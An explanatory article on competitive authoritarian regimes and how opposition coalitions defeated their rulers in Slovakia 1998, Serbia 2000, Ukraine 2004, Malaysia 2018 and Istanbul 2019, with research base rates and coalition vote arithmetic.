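# How opposition coalitions have defeated competitive authoritarian rulers in elections, and whether AI could prevent it

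## What is a competitive authoritarian regime, and how can its ruler lose an election?

A competitive authoritarian regime holds real multiparty elections but abuses state power so heavily that they are unfair. Opposition parties are legal, campaign openly and sometimes win, although the ruler controls most of the television, most of the money and most of the officials who are supposed to enforce the rules impartially. Serbia under Slobodan Milošević and Malaysia under the coalition that governed it until 2018 were both regimes of this kind. Viktor Orbán of Hungary, another such ruler, lost a parliamentary election in April 2026.

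Political scientists have studied these defeats for a quarter of a century, mostly to learn what an opposition has to do to win. AI also raises the question of what a ruler could do to prevent them. To tilt an election, a ruler needs many people to write propaganda, watch opponents, run offices and, if necessary, control the streets. Some of these people have refused at the decisive moment, and a ruler with AI may need fewer of them.

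### Between democracy and elections nobody can lose

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002. Their book *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) applies it to civilian regimes where democratic institutions exist and most people see them as the main way to gain power, but where the incumbent gains a significant advantage over rivals by abusing the state. The incumbent is the ruler or ruling party in office, or their chosen successor. Levitsky and Way counted 33 such regimes as of 1995, which exceeded the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

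Standard definitions of democracy require free elections and broad civil liberties. Levitsky and Way add a reasonably level playing field, and they don't count a regime as democratic if it violates any of these three through abuse of the state. They add it because observers who judge an election by polling day tend to miss unequal access to money and media, which hurts the opposition between elections. For example, a friendly businessman can buy up newspapers on the ruling party's behalf without anyone being arrested or any newspaper being closed. Since every government gains something from being in office, Levitsky and Way call the playing field uneven only when the abuse is widespread, systematic and serious enough to cripple the opposition's ability to organise and compete. Mexico's 1994 vote was technically clean, yet the ruling party admitted to spending thirteen times as much as its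 two main rivals combined.

In other authoritarian regimes, the ruler cannot lose an election. China holds no multiparty national elections. Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Egypt held them after the Cold War, but with so much repression, exclusion and fraud that the result was never in doubt. Levitsky and Way call these regimes hegemonic. Officials in a competitive authoritarian regime, unlike those in a hegemonic one, go into an election thinking they could lose and have to work to prevent it.

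Hyde and Marinov (2011), in *Which Elections Can Be Lost?*, offer a firmer criterion than "thought possible". An election can be lost if the state allows an opposition, more than one party is legal, and voters have a choice of candidates. Of nearly 2,400 first-round national elections between 1945 and 2006, more than 500 did not meet all three conditions. One was Uzbekistan's presidential election of 2000, in which President Karimov's only opponent did not campaign and admitted that he supported Karimov and had voted for him. The standard is deliberately very low. Poland's 1947 election meets it, although the Communists murdered and prosecuted activists of the main opposition party. Hyde and Marinov keep it low because counting only close elections as competitive excludes those that the ruler could have lost but didn't, which distorts any estimate of how often rulers lose.

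Many writers use "electoral autocracy" or "electoral authoritarianism" instead. These labels usually cover every authoritarian regime with multiparty elections, including hegemonic ones. *A “Perfect Dictatorship?”* presents Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) as an electoral autocracy, and Levitsky and Way also list it as competitive authoritarian. Uzbekistan fits only the wider label. Scholars who divide the wider category disagree about where competitive regimes end and hegemonic ones begin. *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival* (Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg 2026) classes an election as hegemonic when irregularities affected its outcome. Levitsky and Way still call a regime competitive when fraud can change a close result, as long as votes continue to matter.

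### How rulers tilt the field

A ruler can control television without owning it, as President Leonid Kuchma did in Ukraine. The stations were private, but the head of Kuchma's administration, who owned a popular channel himself, sent all the major ones written orders, called *temnyki*, on how to cover events.

Ruling parties can have far more money than their opponents. In Taiwan, the ruling Kuomintang used its control of the state to build a business empire worth $4.5 billion, and it outspent its opponents at elections by more than fifty to one.

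Courts can remove a rival whom voters might have chosen. In Malaysia a judiciary packed with loyal judges allowed Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad to imprison his main rival, Anwar Ibrahim, on dubious charges in the late 1990s. (Mahathir returns among the five cases below, on the other side.)

Election rules can also favor the ruling party in less visible ways. *Motståndskraft i konkurrensutsatta autokratier* (Wahman 2013), a Swedish study of how such regimes survive, gives the example of Ghana's 2000 election, for which the authorities had drawn constituencies from the 1984 census. Some constituencies therefore had far more voters than others. The opposition won 17 of the 20 largest and the ruling party 13 of the 20 smallest, so a vote for the opposition counted for less.

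Ghana's opposition still won that election. These devices raise the number of votes a challenger needs, but they don't make the ruler's defeat impossible. Outright fraud raises that number further, because the opposition has to win by more than the ruler can steal. Levitsky and Way estimate that fraud in Serbia in 2000 and in Ukraine in 2004 amounted to about a tenth of the vote, which is enough to reverse a fairly close result but too little to make voting pointless.

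### Why such rulers hold elections at all

The most obvious reason that rulers with this much control still hold elections is legitimacy. In *Elections Without Democracy*, Schedler (2002) describes rulers who want the legitimacy that an election brings without the uncertainty of a democratic one. Another reason is foreign aid, which came almost entirely from the West after the Cold War. Levitsky and Way argue that many autocrats adopted democratic forms to compete for it.

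An election also gives a ruler information. According to *Elections Under Authoritarianism*, a review of the research by Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009), a ruler who sees from the results where the opposition is strong can cut spending there, buy support, or frighten opposition voters into staying at home next time. A poor local result shows the ruler that a local boss is incompetent or disliked.

A less obvious use of elections is to keep the ruler's own party together. Ambitious members want offices, and if they must compete for votes to get them, they can accept the results as fair and keep working for the party. After a crushing victory, anyone thinking of leaving can see that they have no realistic chance of winning office elsewhere. The ruler can also divide the opposition by letting some of its parties into parliament, because those parties then have seats to lose.

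Gandhi and Lust-Okar are wary of these claims. Most of the evidence comes from a few countries, chiefly Mexico, China and Egypt, and scholars have generalised freely from them. Elections can also be useful to a ruler who did not introduce them for that purpose. Many autocrats inherited parliaments and elections from a colonial power and discovered their uses later.

Each of these benefits comes with a danger. An election gives the ruler legitimacy only if people can believe in it, so he has to let real opponents run. Large margins deter defection, which is when officials, judges, police, soldiers or ruling-party politicians refuse to keep serving the incumbent, so shrinking margins presumably encourage it. The information can come too late, because a ruler who has silenced the press may not learn how unpopular he is until the votes are counted. And because everyone knows the election date,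 people who would never risk protesting alone can count on others being angry the same evening.

Dictatorships are more likely to break down in election years. *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (Wig, Nygård and Knutsen, 2017) examined 389 elections in 259 dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. Election years made up 22 percent of all the years but contained half of the breakdowns. The estimated risk of breakdown in an election year is about five times the risk two to five years after an election. Breakdowns include coups and uprisings, so these figures don't show how often rulers lost elections. Electoral defeat and popular uprising can also overlap, as they did in the Philippines in 1986. Ferdinand Marcos called a snap election, the official count gave him a narrow win, crowds refused to believe it, and he stepped down.

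Authoritarian regimes become safer once they have survived their first few competitive elections. Bernhard and colleagues followed 262 authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that the first three competitive elections in a row substantially raise the chance of a transition to democracy, after which the chance falls. Few regimes stay competitive that long. Other ruling parties would like to copy Mexico's PRI, which won easily for decades, but its record is unusual.

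### How often they lose

*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, by Hern and Jacob, provides the most useful base rate. It covers 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024 in which the incumbent or the incumbent's party sought re-election while democracy in that country was eroding. Incumbents lost 30 of the 105, or 29 percent. They lost 22 of 54 elections (41 percent) in countries that were still democracies, but only 8 of 51 (16 percent) in autocracies.

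Rulers of competitive authoritarian regimes therefore lost roughly one election in six. This figure is inexact because the sample includes only elections during a decline, which leaves out a regime that had been equally unfair for thirty years without getting worse. Eight defeats are also few, and recoding a single election would move the figure by two percentage points. Still, if the odds stayed constant, a ruler who faced five such elections would be more likely than not to lose at least one. The odds probably do not stay constant, given what Bernhard and colleagues found about survivors. They also differ with what the opposition does. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that oppositions beat backsliding incumbents in 50 percent of elections when all of them joined in a coalition and in 23 percent when they formed none, though that comparison alone cannot show that the coalition made the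 difference.

Hern and Jacob also asked which abuses lose a ruler votes. Everyone can see when a ruler jails opponents or shuts down a newspaper, but court packing and changes to media ownership rules are hard for non-lawyers to follow. Rulers who repress visibly are more likely to be defeated, though mostly in democracies. The link is weaker in autocracies, where voters may see what is happening but be unable to act on it because the election is compromised.

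A base rate of this kind counts only elections that took place, so it leaves out rulers who avoid losing by not holding the vote. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened after each national election since 1945. In the least democratic countries, only 56 percent of elections were followed by another on schedule, and in 17 percent of cases the next one came late or never. In the most democratic countries, the next election came late or never in 2 percent of cases.

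### Losing the vote, leaving office, becoming a democracy

An incumbent can lose the vote without the opposition taking office, and the opposition can take office without the country becoming more democratic. News reports of an opposition victory tend to treat these three events as one.

Hyde and Marinov observe that leaders who rig elections sometimes lose anyway, and that those who lose do not always give up power. In Serbia in 2000, Milošević's supporters on the election commission inflated his total to deny his opponent a first-round majority, and it took strikes and mass protest to make him resign. Whether an incumbent lost can also depend on how losing is defined. In Slovakia in 1998, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's party came first but lost the government because its opponents together held a majority of seats. A scholar would record this as a defeat if the test were who governed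 afterwards, but not if it were who finished first. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose data on the end of dictatorships many later studies use, counted an election as ending a regime only if the winner was allowed to take office.

It is even less certain that a new government will make the country more democratic. Wahman compares Ghana after 2000 with Kenya after 2002, when a united opposition removed a party that had ruled since the 1960s. Ghana's new government liberalised media law and gave the election commission more independence. Kenya's new president, Mwai Kibaki, dropped the power-sharing deal that had held his coalition together and named 19 of the 22 election commissioners himself. He stayed in office after a 2007 election that observers found had been manipulated. His incentives had changed, since a party in power can benefit from the same biased courts and compliant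 broadcasters it objected to in opposition.

Kenya's experience was common. In *How Oppositions Turn Authoritarian*, Choi and Shen-Bayh (2025) studied more than 40 African elections since 1990 in which the opposition beat an incumbent who had been eroding democracy, and found that democracy stagnated or declined afterwards in half of them. Bernhard and colleagues counted 208 regime failures from any cause, of which 98 led to democracy and 110 to another autocracy. Democracy looks more likely to follow when the fallen regime was competitive. In *Portents of Pluralism*, Brownlee studied 158 regimes from 1975 to 2004 and found that competitive authoritarian regimes were no more likely than others to lose power, but that electoral democracy was significantly more likely to follow when they did.

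A ruling party can keep winning even when elections are fair. Wahman points out that South Africa had held fair elections since apartheid without a change of ruling party, because the party was popular. In Mexico, by the time the PRI lost the 2000 election, economic reforms had already stripped it of much of the patronage that kept it in power, so its defeat was as much a result of a more open system as a cause of one.

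### The five cases

Most of the evidence on how oppositions win under these conditions comes from five elections, in Slovakia, Serbia, Ukraine, Malaysia and Istanbul, but the cases differ. Levitsky and Way count the four countries as competitive authoritarian. Slovakia's place is disputed, because the journalist Fareed Zakaria called it an "illiberal democracy" in the 1997 essay that made the phrase famous. On that view, Mečiar's defeat was an ordinary, if hard-fought, change of government. In Ukraine the loser was the successor backed by the outgoing president, rather than the president himself. In Istanbul, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party lost the election for Turkey's largest city twice in three months, but he stayed in power, so the case can show how to win an unfair vote but not how a national ruler comes to leave office.

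| Election | Incumbent | Challenger | Office at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 25–26 September 1998 | Vladimír Mečiar, prime minister | Mikuláš Dzurinda's Slovak Democratic Coalition and allied parties | Parliament, and through it the government |
| Serbia, 24 September 2000 | Slobodan Milošević, president of Yugoslavia | Vojislav Koštunica, Democratic Opposition of Serbia | Presidency of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) |
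| Ukraine, 31 October and 21 November 2004; runoff repeated 26 December | Viktor Yanukovych, prime minister and President Kuchma's chosen successor | Viktor Yushchenko | Presidency |
| Malaysia, 9 May 2018 | Najib Razak, prime minister, Barisan Nasional | Mahathir Mohamad, Pakatan Harapan | Federal parliament, and through it the government |
| Istanbul, 31 March 2019; rerun 23 June | Binali Yıldırım, candidate of President Erdoğan's party | Ekrem İmamoğlu, Republican People's Party | Mayor of the city |

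## How did the oppositions win in Slovakia, Serbia, Ukraine, Malaysia and Istanbul?

Each of the five victories began with a bargain among politicians who had been rivals. In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad made a deal with Anwar Ibrahim, who was in prison and had also been jailed years earlier under Mahathir's own government. None of the bargains included every opposition party. What the parties had to agree on depended on the office, because parties can run separate lists for parliament and combine their seats afterwards, while only one candidate can win a presidency or a mayoralty.

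### Slovakia, 1998

Four months before the vote, Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's party, the Movement for a Democratic Slovakia (HZDS), changed the rules for pre-electoral coalitions. In these coalitions, parties agree to run a joint list or candidate or to divide districts among themselves. The new law counted a party's votes toward its coalition's seats only if that party won 5 percent of the vote on its own, so a small party gained nothing by joining a coalition.

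Public television also favored Mečiar. According to *The Slovak Republic Parliamentary Elections, 25 and 26 September 1998*, a report by the election observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE/ODIHR), the main public channel gave the government and its parties about 74 percent of political airtime, excluding the slots reserved for party broadcasts. Two-thirds of the channel's coverage of the largest opposition group was negative.

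That group (the Christian Democrats, the Democratic Union, the Democratic Party, the Social Democrats and the Greens) got round the new rule by registering as a single party, the Slovak Democratic Coalition (SDK). HZDS asked the Supreme Court to keep the SDK off the ballot, arguing partly that a party could not call itself a coalition, but lost. Three Hungarian minority parties merged in the same way. The Party of the Democratic Left and the Party of Civic Understanding each ran alone, so Mečiar's main opponents had four lists in total.

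The SDK's leader, Mikuláš Dzurinda, cycled across the country to meet voters. Non-governmental organisations ran a turnout drive called OK '98 (OK stands for "civic campaign" in Slovak). Activists marched from town to town and held rock concerts for first-time voters and forums with candidates from all sides. OK '98 was officially neutral, but higher turnout was likely to help the opposition because Mečiar's supporters were mostly older, rural people who would vote anyway. Overall turnout was 84.2 percent. Among first-time voters it was 80 percent, according to Bunce and Wolchik's *Defining and Domesticating the Electoral Model* (2006).

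HZDS still came first, with 27.0 percent of the vote and 43 of the 150 seats, against 26.3 percent and 42 seats for the SDK. Mečiar lost power because he had almost nobody to govern with. One of his two coalition partners fell below the threshold, and the other, the Slovak National Party, raised his total to only 57 seats. The four opposition lists together won 58 percent of the vote and 93 seats, and formed a government under Dzurinda.

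### Serbia, 2000

Slobodan Milošević did not have to face the voters in 2000, because his term as president of Yugoslavia ran until July 2001 and parliament chose the president. On 6 July 2000 his majority in parliament changed the constitution within a few hours so that voters would elect the president directly, and three weeks later the authorities called an election for 24 September. Bunce and Wolchik think he expected the divided opposition to need more time, and wanted the election held before winter brought heating shortages.

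The authorities refused to let ODIHR observe, so OSCE/ODIHR's *Elections in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, 24 September 2000* (2000) relies on information from others. One monitoring project found that state television news gave 70 percent of its political time to Milošević, the government and the ruling parties, without a single critical remark. Parties outside the governing coalition got 9 percent. A Belgrade human rights group counted about 2,500 detentions of political activists between May and September.

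Eighteen parties joined the Democratic Opposition of Serbia (DOS). They ranged from social democrats to Christian democrats and included Hungarian and Muslim minority parties, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Serbia, Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, Parliamentary Election, 23 December 2000* (2001). Zoran Djindjić led the largest party, but he gave up the presidential candidacy to Vojislav Koštunica, who polled better. Koštunica had lost a university post under communism, lived modestly and was a moderate nationalist, so Milošević could not easily portray him as an enemy of the nation. Djindjić also stood to gain, because he expected a presidential victory to lead soon to parliamentary elections, after which he could become prime minister.

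Two opponents of Milošević did not back Koštunica. Vuk Drašković's Serbian Renewal Movement, until recently the strongest opposition party, ran its own candidate and did badly. The day after the vote, Drašković admitted that this had been a mistake, according to OHR's *RTRS News Summary, 25 September 2000* (2000), a digest of Bosnian Serb broadcasts. Montenegro's government boycotted the election, and only about a quarter of voters there took part. The boycott probably reduced Koštunica's vote.

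Koštunica toured Serbia, while Milošević campaigned for about a week in a few towns. Otpor ("Resistance"), a movement that students had founded in 1998 to defend the independence of their universities, did much of the persuading. By 2000 it had 30,000 to 40,000 activists in about 120 branches. They mocked the regime with street theatre and posters, recruited in small towns where the parties were weak, and pressed the party leaders to unite behind a candidate who could win. By late afternoon on polling day, the observer group CeSID was worried about low turnout and sent volunteers to bring out more voters.

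Those last votes may have mattered, because a candidate needed more than half to avoid a runoff. RFE/RL reported the election commission's final figures as 48.96 percent for Koštunica and 38.62 for Milošević. Central Europe Review's *Yugoslav elections* printed the DOS count, in which Koštunica led by 52.54 percent to 35.01. After Milošević resigned, the commission published a corrected result that put Koštunica at 50.24 percent. That December, DOS won about 65 percent of the vote and 176 of the 250 seats in Serbia's own parliament.

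### Ukraine, 2004

Ukraine's rulers put false competitors on the ballot in the 2004 presidential election. Most of the 24 candidates were what Ukrainians called "technical candidates", who had no following and ran to help Prime Minister Viktor Yanukovych. Every candidate could nominate two members to each of more than 33,000 polling-station commissions. The technical candidates' nominees usually sided with Yanukovych's, giving him a working majority.

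The best evidence about such candidates is the signatures they needed to register. OSCE/ODIHR's *Ukraine Presidential Election, 31 October, 21 November and 26 December 2004* (2005) notes that the 16 weakest candidates together claimed more than 10 million supporting signatures and then received fewer than 500,000 votes. Local officials also campaigned for Yanukovych in 22 of the country's 27 regions, and students and public employees reported threats if they did not support him.

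His main opponent was Viktor Yushchenko, a former prime minister under President Kuchma. Yushchenko ran as an independent. In July 2004 his bloc, Our Ukraine, formed a coalition called People's Power with Yulia Tymoshenko's bloc. She agreed not to run, and in return he privately promised to nominate her as prime minister, which he did the following January. The Socialist leader, Oleksandr Moroz, ran separately and came third with 5.8 percent. Moroz then endorsed Yushchenko for the runoff in exchange for Yushchenko's support for constitutional changes that would move powers from the president to parliament. The Communists, with 5 percent, backed neither man.

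Yushchenko campaigned against corruption and for joining the European Union. Six cities refused his plane permission to land. In September he fell gravely ill from dioxin poisoning and couldn't campaign properly for four weeks, so Tymoshenko held rallies in his place. A youth movement called Pora ("It's Time") did much of what Otpor had done in Serbia.

| Vote | Yushchenko | Yanukovych |
|---|---|---|
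| First round, 31 October | 39.90% | 39.26% |
| Runoff, 21 November (annulled) | 46.61% | 49.46% |
| Repeat runoff, 26 December | 51.99% | 44.20% |

The Supreme Court annulled the November runoff after mass protests. In the December rerun, Yushchenko's official total rose by about 0.9 million votes, while Yanukovych's fell by more than 2.2 million. A fall that large would be expected if fraud had inflated his November total, but it doesn't measure the extent of the fraud, because some of his voters may have stayed at home in December or changed their minds.

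### Malaysia, 2018

Barisan Nasional, the coalition led by the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), and its predecessor had governed Malaysia since independence in 1957. In 2013 Barisan lost the popular vote to the opposition by 47 percent to 51 but kept power, winning 133 of the 222 seats, because its rural districts had far fewer voters than the opposition's urban ones.

In March 2018, six weeks before the election, Malaysia's parliament approved new boundaries that moved more opposition voters into crowded districts. By polling day, Bangi, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 179,000 voters, while Igan, in rural Sarawak, had fewer than 20,000. The authorities also held the vote on a Wednesday, when many people who worked far away would find it hard to travel home to vote.

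Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister from 1981 to 2003, had left UMNO in 2016 over a scandal surrounding Prime Minister Najib Razak and founded the party Bersatu. He then joined Pakatan Harapan, the opposition coalition built around the party of Anwar Ibrahim, the deputy he had dismissed and jailed in the 1990s. Anwar was in prison again, on a later conviction.

In January 2018 the coalition publicly agreed that Mahathir would be prime minister and Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah, his deputy. The new government would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who would later succeed Mahathir. The four parties divided the 165 districts of peninsular Malaysia, with 52 for Bersatu, 51 for Anwar's party, 35 for the largely Chinese Democratic Action Party and 27 for Amanah, a moderate Islamic party. When the registrar temporarily dissolved Bersatu in April, all four ran on the peninsula under the symbol of Anwar's party.

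The Islamist party PAS refused to join. It had broken with the earlier opposition alliance in 2015, mainly because it wanted to introduce Islamic criminal law, and it ran against both sides in most districts. This divided the opposition among the Malay voters it most needed to win over.

Najib's scandal concerned 1MDB, a state investment fund from which, according to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates took $4.5 billion. Nearly $700 million had turned up in Najib's bank accounts, which he called a Saudi gift. Mahathir linked the missing money to the 6 percent sales tax Najib had introduced in 2015, which voters noticed when they shopped. Pakatan promised to abolish the tax within 100 days. Mahathir, who was 92, could also appeal to rural Malays who had voted for UMNO all their lives, largely while he was its leader.

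Pakatan won 113 seats with about 46 percent of the vote, and Warisan, an allied party in the state of Sabah, won eight. Barisan fell to 79 seats and 34 percent, too few votes to stay in power even with the new boundaries. PAS won 18 seats with 17 percent. The pollster Merdeka Center estimated that Pakatan won nearly all Chinese voters but less than a third of Malays, so Barisan lost partly because the Malays who left it split between Pakatan and PAS.

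### Istanbul, 2019

President Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) and its predecessors had run Istanbul since Erdoğan became mayor in 1994. By 2019, businessmen friendly to the government owned most national television channels and newspapers. The AKP's candidate for mayor, Binali Yıldırım, was a former prime minister, and Erdoğan campaigned for him as if his own office were at stake. Food prices had risen steeply after a currency crisis in 2018, so in February 2019 the government opened municipal stalls that sold cheap vegetables in Istanbul and Ankara.

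The secular Republican People's Party (CHP) and the nationalist İYİ Party divided the big cities between them, and each told its voters to support the other's candidate. In Istanbul, both parties backed the CHP's Ekrem İmamoğlu, the little-known mayor of an outlying district.

These two parties were not enough. About one Istanbul voter in eight had chosen the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) in the 2018 parliamentary election, but İYİ's Turkish nationalists would not share an alliance with it. The HDP instead stood aside, meaning that it did not run, so that its voters could support a stronger challenger. It asked for no offices and signed no pact. The HDP had reason to want the AKP beaten, because the government had jailed its former leader, Selahattin Demirtaş, and removed dozens of its mayors. A small Islamist party, Saadet, did run and took about 1.2 percent in March, several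 times the winning margin.

The CHP had long campaigned as though AKP voters were backward, but İmamoğlu treated them with respect. A CHP campaign handbook titled "Radical Love" advised candidates to ignore Erdoğan and love the people who loved him. İmamoğlu visited markets and mosques, embraced hecklers, and talked about the cost of living and waste in the city budget. He barely mentioned Erdoğan. His slogan for the rerun, "Everything will be fine", came from a teenager who shouted it at his campaign bus.

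On 31 March İmamoğlu won by 13,729 votes out of more than eight million, or 48.8 percent to 48.6. The election board annulled the result in May. In the rerun on 23 June he won by about 806,000 votes, with 54.2 percent to 45.0. He gained roughly 570,000 votes and Yıldırım lost about 220,000, at nearly the same turnout. The several small left-wing parties that had withdrawn in İmamoğlu's favour had too few voters to explain the difference. Many people who had not voted for him in March, including some AKP supporters, evidently objected to having to vote again.

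### The electoral model

The Slovak, Serbian and Ukrainian campaigns resembled one another partly because activists had copied them. Bunce and Wolchik (2006), in *International diffusion and postcommunist electoral revolutions*, call what they copied the electoral model. It is a set of campaign methods for an opposition facing an unfair election:

- unite the opposition parties, or enough of them
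- register voters and get them to the polls, especially the young
- press the authorities for fairer election commissions and better voter lists
- use independent media to answer the official ones
- watch the polling stations and produce an independent count
- prepare protests in case the ruler loses and will not leave

Bunce and Wolchik trace this combination of methods to the Philippines in 1986 and Chile in 1988, where Ferdinand Marcos and Augusto Pinochet each called a vote expecting to win it. Oppositions in postcommunist countries put the methods together between 1996 and 1998. Serbs protested for three months when Milošević refused to recognise opposition victories in local elections. Their example encouraged protesters in neighbouring Bulgaria, where the government fell and a united opposition won the election that followed. Romania's opposition united and defeated a sitting president.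 Slovakia's campaign was the first to use every part of the model except protest, which was unnecessary because Mečiar conceded.

Activists then spread these methods to other countries. Slovaks who had worked on OK '98 advised the Croatian opposition, which won in early 2000, and then the Serbs. The Serbs added mass protest after the vote, because Milošević, unlike Mečiar, refused to accept defeat. Veterans of Otpor later trained Georgians, who forced out President Eduard Shevardnadze in 2003. They also trained the founders of Pora in Ukraine, and the Pontis Foundation in Bratislava trained Ukrainians as well.

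More than a hundred participants interviewed by Bunce and Wolchik gave similar reasons why this worked. They believed that rulers in the region had learned similar tricks under communism and that similar methods would beat them. A victory in a neighboring country also persuaded people that the effort was worthwhile.

By 2006 Bunce and Wolchik counted eight countries where the model had succeeded, about 40 percent of the postcommunist countries where it could have succeeded. It failed in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Kazakhstan. They expected more failures because the first countries to try something new tend to be those where conditions favour it. Later imitators are encouraged by the early successes and underestimate the work, and their rulers have seen those successes too. Kuchma kept Georgian and Serbian activists out of Ukraine. After his fall, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev,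 raised student stipends to give students less reason to form their own Otpor, and Vladimir Putin backed an official youth movement in Russia.

### How much did foreign money matter?

Western governments and foundations paid for a good deal of this. At the end of 1997, Slovak opposition leaders, the American ambassadors to Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and four American organisations that promote democracy abroad met at Vienna airport to plan how to unseat Mečiar. One of the four organisations, the International Republican Institute (IRI), then sent Slovaks to the Hungarian and Czech elections of 1998 to practise as election monitors, as IRI's *Slovakia's 1998 Parliamentary Elections* (1998) recounts. In Serbia, the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, tripled its support in 1999 and raised it by another 50% in 2000.

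Some of the help went to election administration rather than to the ruler's opponents. According to IFES's *On-Site Technical Assistance Program in Slovakia Final Report, December 1999* (1999), the aims of one American programme included better-trained poll workers and better election administration, and Slovakia's Interior Ministry helped define those aims.

Some critics concluded that Washington had engineered the victories by funding oppositions that would be friendly in office. Putin used a version of this argument to justify closer state supervision of foreign-funded organisations in Russia. The pattern of opposition successes gives the argument some support. Milošević survived the protests of 1996–97 when the United States was not involved, but fell in 2000 after it became heavily involved. American officials condemned the fraud in Ukraine in 2004 but reacted far more mildly to Azerbaijan's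 2005 election, in which the ruling party kept power.

Bunce and Wolchik concede this correlation but reject the conclusion. Most American money went to civic groups and election procedures rather than to parties. Russia also spent heavily on the other side in Ukraine, by Russian accounts far more than the United States spent directly on the campaign. The people who ran the campaigns consistently told Bunce and Wolchik that American help had made only a marginal difference.

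The last point is the weakest. Activists have reason to play down foreign help, out of pride and because their opponents call them puppets. A better argument is that donors prefer countries where the opposition already looks capable of winning, so aid and victory would go together even if the aid made little difference. The comparisons with Azerbaijan and with Serbia in 1996 can't settle whether aid mattered, because both the local opposition and the American attitude differed in each pair.

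Foreign help was probably most useful when it provided what local activists could not easily supply themselves, such as training by people who had already won or pressure on party leaders who distrusted one another. Bunce and Wolchik acknowledge that the United States helped to bring the Slovak and Serbian oppositions together. In a contest as close as Serbia's, a little help could have decided whether Koštunica passed 50 percent, though it could not have produced his other 2.4 million votes.

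The oppositions in Malaysia and Istanbul won without relying on a foreign-backed campaign of this kind. Foreign donors had given some money to Malaysian civic groups in earlier years, but the most important outside help there probably came unintentionally from American prosecutors. While trying to recover stolen assets, they published details about 1MDB that Malaysia's own attorney general had declined to pursue.

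### What the five had in common

In all five cases the ruler left the main challenger on the ballot. In Slovakia the ruling HZDS went to court against the opposition SDK, and the Malaysian authorities dissolved Mahathir's party, but both opponents found another legal way to run.

The winners also had experience of governing or winning elections. Slovakia's opposition parties had governed together for part of 1994, then lost the next election after failing to unite. Serbian opposition parties had controlled town halls since the protests of 1996–97. Yushchenko's bloc had come first in the party-list vote of 2002, Malaysia's opposition had run two of the country's richest states since 2008, and İmamoğlu had been a district mayor for five years.

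In each case, most opposition votes went to parties willing to govern together or back one candidate. The Serbian Renewal Movement, Malaysia's PAS and Turkey's Saadet did not join them, but the opposition still won. Every winning campaign accused the ruler's side of wasting or stealing public money, for example through privatisations for Mečiar's friends or through 1MDB. The challengers also sought votes outside their strongholds. Otpor campaigned in small towns, Mahathir spoke to rural Malays, and İmamoğlu visited conservative neighbourhoods where the AKP was strong.

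Other features that writers often treat as essential were present in only some of the cases.

| | Slovakia | Serbia | Ukraine | Malaysia | Istanbul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint list or candidate from the start | No, four lists | Yes, without Drašković | Yes, without Moroz | Yes, without PAS | Yes, with the HDP standing aside |
| Challenger had held high office under the same ruler or ruling party | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
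| Foreign-backed turnout or youth campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Recent economic slump | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Won more than half the vote | Yes, four lists combined | Yes, in the corrected count | Yes, in the repeat runoff | No | Only in the rerun |

The economic row may be the most surprising. Serbia's economy had shrunk to about 40 percent of its size a decade earlier, and Turkey had just been through a recession, but Ukraine's economy was among the fastest growing in Europe in the year Yanukovych lost. Malaysia's was growing too, though many voters were angry about the cost of living.

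## Must opposition parties form a coalition to win?

Suppose a district elects one member of parliament. The incumbent's candidate gets 45 percent of the vote, opposition party A gets 30 percent and opposition party B gets 25 percent. The incumbent's candidate wins by 15 points even though most people voted for the opposition. This is why almost everyone who advises opposition parties tells them to unite.

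### What standing aside can achieve

If B stands aside, only some of its voters will move to A. Others will stay at home or vote for the incumbent. If a share *t* of B's voters moves to A and a share *d* moves to the incumbent, A ends up with 30 + 25*t* and the incumbent with 45 + 25*d*, as percentages of the people who voted originally. A wins only if 25(*t* − *d*) is more than 15, so *t* − *d* has to exceed 0.6.

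An opposition coalition can lose even when most of the partner's supporters follow its instructions. If the incumbent starts with 45 percent of the vote, party A with 30 and party B with 25, and B asks its supporters to vote for A, the result depends on what the others do. If 75 percent of B's voters move to A and 20 percent to the incumbent, A loses by 48.75 to 50. If only 65 percent move to A but all the others stay at home, A wins by 46.25 to 45. B's supporters who dislike A enough to vote for the incumbent hurt A more than those who stay at home, because each of their votes cancels out one for A.

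In general, *t* − *d* must exceed the incumbent's lead over the remaining challenger, divided by the vote of the party that withdraws. If A withdrew in favour of B, the figure would be 20/30, or about 0.67, which favours running A, the larger party, unless its voters are more willing to switch. If B could count on a net 70 percent of A's voters, and A on a net 50 percent of B's, B would win the district and A would lose it. A party whose supporters are reluctant to switch can therefore demand more than its size would justify.

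Standing aside for another opposition candidate isn't enough to win when the incumbent has more than half the vote, because the opposition then has to win over some of the incumbent's supporters. It also matters less under proportional representation, where parties that clear the threshold can combine their seats after the election, as Slovakia's opposition parties did in 1998.

### Why parties still run against each other

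South Korea's opposition lost a much easier contest in 1987. The military regime's candidate for president, Roh Tae-woo, won with 36 percent of the vote, while his two main opponents, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, took 54 percent between them, according to Gandhi and Ong's *Committed or Conditional Democrats* (2019). If each had 27 percent, either could have won with a net gain of just over a third of the other's voters. But neither would withdraw. Both men won the presidency in the 1990s, so each had reason to think he could win.

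Only one person can be president, so the other candidates want something in return for withdrawing, usually a promise of office. No court will enforce such a promise, and parties that have never governed have no record of keeping their word. In Kenya, for example, Mwai Kibaki dropped his power-sharing deal after winning the 2002 election.

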